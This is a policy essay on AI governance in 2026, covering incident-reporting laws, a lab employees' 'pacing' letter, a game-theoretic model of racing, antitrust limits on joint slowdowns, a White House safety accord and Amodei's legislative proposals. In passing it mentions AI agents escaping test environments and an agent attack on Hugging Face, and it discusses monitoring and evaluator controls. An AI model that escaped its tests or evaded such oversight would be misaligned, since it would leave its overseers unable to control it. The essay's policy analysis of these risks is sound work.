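Legal scholars call it an incompletely theorized agreement when people agree on what to do and leave aside why, because their deeper dispute won't end soon and the practical problem can't wait. Countries with very different philosophies supported the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. American scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. It is hard to know how much their unity contributed, since the American and Soviet governments had their own reasons to sign. Nanotechnology researchers, by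 contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003, which left people with a caricature of their field.

Incident reporting is a good test of this kind of cooperation. Suppose a law requires AI companies to tell a regulator within three days when one of their systems causes or nearly causes serious harm. A researcher of present harms could support it because a patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot can't know that a thousand others got the same advice. The reports would reveal the pattern and help the victims hold the company to account. A researcher of extinction could support the same law because nobody can collect data on extinctions, and near misses are the closest substitute. A rising number of systems escaping their test environments, for example, would be a warning.

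Neither has to accept the other's reasons, but they would want somewhat different laws:

| Question for the drafters | Researcher of present harms | Researcher of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| What must companies report? | Harm to real people, including small harms that recur | Near misses, even if nobody was hurt |
| Which systems should the law cover? | Those in use, including simple ones that sort job applications | The most capable, including unreleased ones |
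| Who should see the reports? | The public, and especially the people affected | Regulators and other developers first, with some details kept secret |

A law could cover both columns, although it would cost more. The last row is harder, because publishing a full account of how an agent broke into a company might help someone repeat the attack. A reasonable compromise is to publish what happened and whom it harmed, but give the technical method only to people who can fix the weakness.

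The most serious objection is that a joint policy can hide a conflict over money until after the law has passed. If the regulator can afford 40 investigators, somebody has to decide how many will study hiring software and how many will study escaped agents. The people who campaigned together for the law would then compete for the regulator's budget. The experiments with headlines about extinction did not test for this rivalry.

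This is a reason to write the division into the agreement, for instance by guaranteeing each kind of work a minimum share. The law is still worth pursuing, since both groups would be worse off with no investigators. Vague agreements are much less useful, because everyone can endorse "responsible AI" and a company can then quote the endorsement in its advertising without changing what it does.

Researchers who stop arguing about reasons in order to win one policy may also miss a better policy that both sides would have preferred, and that they might have found with another year of argument. An agreement of this kind is best for urgent and specific measures, and people should expect to revise it.

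### Slowing down together

More than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies called for another kind of cooperation in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Their central request, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools ..." automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted to make a slowdown possible if it ever became necessary, but weren't asking for an immediate one.

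The signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma. In that situation, each side does better by putting itself first whatever the other does, but when both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

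In the race model described earlier, teams could choose any level of safety, but two choices are enough to show what might make caution stable. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new AI system carefully or to hurry. The invented numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for A, and the same numbers apply to B with the roles swapped.

| A's choice | B's choice | No rule | Smaller gain from hurrying | Penalty of 3 for hurrying |
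|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hurries | Careful | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Careful | Hurries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hurries | Hurries | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With no rule, A should hurry. If B is careful, hurrying gets A 8 instead of 6, and if B hurries, it gets A 3 instead of 1. B reasons the same way, so both hurry and get 3, when each could have had 6 if both had been careful.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, in effect disputes the 8. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints, he wrote that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, so caution is good business. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar point, saying that customers won't buy a dangerous product.

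If they are right, the fourth column applies, and a developer that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too. But it should still hurry if it expects its rival to hurry, so its choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*. A can then expect 6*p* + (1 − *p*) from care and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from hurrying, so care is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Less trust would be needed if a careful developer lost less when its rival hurried. If it got 2 instead of 1, *p* would only have to be above a half.

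A penalty works without trust between the developers, since A does better to be careful whatever B does (last column). Any penalty above 2 is enough, because A gains 2 by hurrying in either case. The table omits the public's losses, which are a reason to impose the penalty even if both developers would rather hurry.

Customers can cancel a subscription to an unreliable chatbot, but they cannot punish a company for risks they do not notice, such as those it takes with a model it has not released. Sacks's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary products than for the experiments that worry people most.

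Developers also compete again with every new model, which gives them another reason to be careful. Suppose each developer stays careful until the other hurries, and then hurries for good. With no rule in place, this threat is enough to keep both careful if each round has at least a 40 per cent chance of being followed by another. (At 40 per cent, a developer that hurries gets 8 now and can expect 2 later, the same total of 10 that it can expect from staying careful.) But a developer that thinks its next model will win the race outright has no reason to fear retaliation, so cooperation could fail when the danger is greatest.

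### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote on 13 September that they were the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to. He also told them to stop pretending that this required a change in antitrust law.

That advice carries some legal risk because the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint slowdown raises significant problems because opponents can describe it as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Eight days after Sacks's post, Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that a new antitrust suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development,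 possibly harming paying subscribers.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspected the companies of trying to keep competitors out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes other current and former officials who think existing law allows genuine cooperation on safety. One of them, Jonathan Kanter, said no exemption was needed "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

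Both sides could be right, because they are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. According to a 2014 policy statement, companies that share technical information about cyberattacks are unlikely to break antitrust law. By analogy, engineers at rival companies could probably warn one another about a model that had learned to escape from tests. An agreement about when to release models, or how capable to make them, is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Companies also have less guidance than before. According to the newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not yet replaced them.

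The way companies describe an agreement may affect how courts see it. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the companies had put themselves in a difficult position by calling for a slowdown, when they could have proposed shared safety procedures and let the delay follow from those. David Lawrence, formerly of the Justice Department, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and are lawful.

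Competition law can also protect safety. The European Commission fined car makers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to clean exhaust fumes beyond what the law required. AI companies that agreed to do only the legal minimum on safety might face similar penalties.

A statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress required every leading developer to wait before using a new model to build the next one, each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals. The problem is therefore a better argument for legislation than for an exemption from antitrust law.

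### Cheating

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. President Trump called it morally binding. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out.

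An accord without penalties leaves the numbers in the table almost unchanged. It may still build trust if the auditors are good enough to convince each company that the others are keeping their word. That trust would help if the fourth column is correct, but would make no difference if the third is.

A rule with penalties deters hurrying only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is large enough. If inspectors detect one case in four, a penalty of 3 amounts to only 0.75 on average, and it would have to exceed 8 to deter anyone. Outsiders can easily see a product launch, but not a company using an unreleased model to improve its successor. This is the strongest reason for placing independent evaluators inside companies, with access like that of employees. If they raised the chance of detection from one in four to three in four, any penalty above about 2.7 would be enough.

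Developers abroad are harder to inspect. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, and Axios reported that many American companies and officials fear China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. The White House has taken a small step towards cooperation by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The hotline can't be used to verify that anyone has slowed down, but it might keep one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. The two countries can also use it without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

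### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei published that essay on 30 November. He had called for a slowdown in September, and he now set out five principles for a law. The Japanese report Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) summarises them:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and make serious incidents public.
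- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models, and officials could block training or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's capabilities.

Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research on the next generation. These voluntary steps partly support Sacks by showing that a company can slow down without permission. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. That gap is roughly what one would expect from a company that is willing to be careful but worried about its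 rivals, or from one that is only making a gesture.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, including work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. By 12 September, Astra was in public use, and a senator was demanding its withdrawal.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his reasoning that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. The arithmetic is sound. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.25 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million pays 50 per cent.

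But Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most of those small models. Small models that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous, so one threshold can't fully protect both start-ups and the public. Lawmakers could instead base duties on what a model can do and fund some of the testing with a levy on the largest companies.

The worry about capture is more convincing when it concerns the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from the company it examines has a strong reason not to upset it. The article also describes family and financial ties between Anthropic and a funder of METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. None of this shows that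 either evaluator is biased. A regulator could remove most of the suspicion by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from industry-wide fees.

Drafting laws raises the same problem. In September, someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had written and shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said officials had wanted to see its ideas written as a bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill would have overridden some state laws without providing the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had said should be the condition for overriding them. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. Public criticism may have helped bring about this change, which is a reason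 for lawmakers to publish such drafts themselves.

The truce between researchers could extend to some measures on Amodei's list more easily than to others. Someone who studies discrimination has her own reasons to want risk assessments, outside audits and public reports of incidents, if they cover discrimination. The waiting period offers her very little, because it is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check it. Its supporters will have to justify it by pointing to that danger.

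Liability may be the clearest case of agreement without shared reasons. Sacks opposes an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules. Representative Ro Khanna, who wants to ban self-improving AI, calls for mandatory liability and criminal penalties. They disagree about almost everything else, but all three want courts to be able to hold AI companies to account. This agreement helps with accidents like the one at Hugging Face, but not with extinction.

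### Warning people without exaggerating

People who want to lower the risk have a duty to the public to describe it accurately. They also have a practical reason to do so, because cooperation that depends on alarm is fragile.

A first step can be to state probabilities. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that after Amodei's September essay, Khanna asked him to share his "P(doom)", his probability of catastrophe. The question was fair, though Amodei had earlier put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", which could mean 1 per cent or one in a million, a ten-thousandfold difference. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

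Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the odds. He is right, so a useful estimate also has to state its conditions rather than give a single number. A legislator who reads "Ten per cent by 2040 if companies carry on as they are, and 4 per cent if this law passes" can see what the law is supposed to achieve. The date lets people judge later whether the forecaster was sensible.

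Explaining how a harm could happen helps because other people can then look for the weak step. VandeHei and Allen describe companies that fear their creations "could slip beyond human control", which is alarming but hard to examine. The case for a 60-day waiting period is more specific. A new model may have a flaw that testers need weeks to find, and the flaw may spread if the company has already used that model to build the next one. Critics can ask how often testers have found serious flaws after the first two weeks, and if they almost never do, 60 days is too long.

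VandeHei and Allen's column was headlined "Stop us, please!", though Amodei had written that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". A reader who saw only the headline would have thought Amodei wanted what Sanders and Casar want. Sacks exaggerated in the other direction when he suggested that the call for a slowdown might be "an election-season psyop". Neither exaggeration helps a legislator decide whether the right wait is 14 days, 90 days or none.

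Another option is to choose policies that are worth having even if the risk is small, because people can defend them without exaggeration. If incident reporting cost $50 million a year and prevented $60 million of ordinary harm, such as fraud and bad medical advice, it would be worth having even if the chance of extinction were zero.

The value of a long delay depends on the risk and on how much the delay would reduce it. If each life is valued at $10 million, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion. A delay costing $500 billion that halved the risk would be worth its cost if the risk were above one in 80,000. If the delay removed only a thousandth of the risk, the risk would have to be above one in 160. The usual doubts about such calculations apply, but the comparison shows the importance of how much risk a policy would remove, which campaigners tend to discuss much less than the size of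 the danger.

The July letter mostly avoids exaggeration because its signatories asked for preparation. OpenAI, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that AI progress "may" at some point become so fast that the world needs to slow it. Someone who thinks this has a one in twenty chance of happening can still want the tools for slowing it to be ready. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". He may be right, but people can support the letter without agreeing with him.
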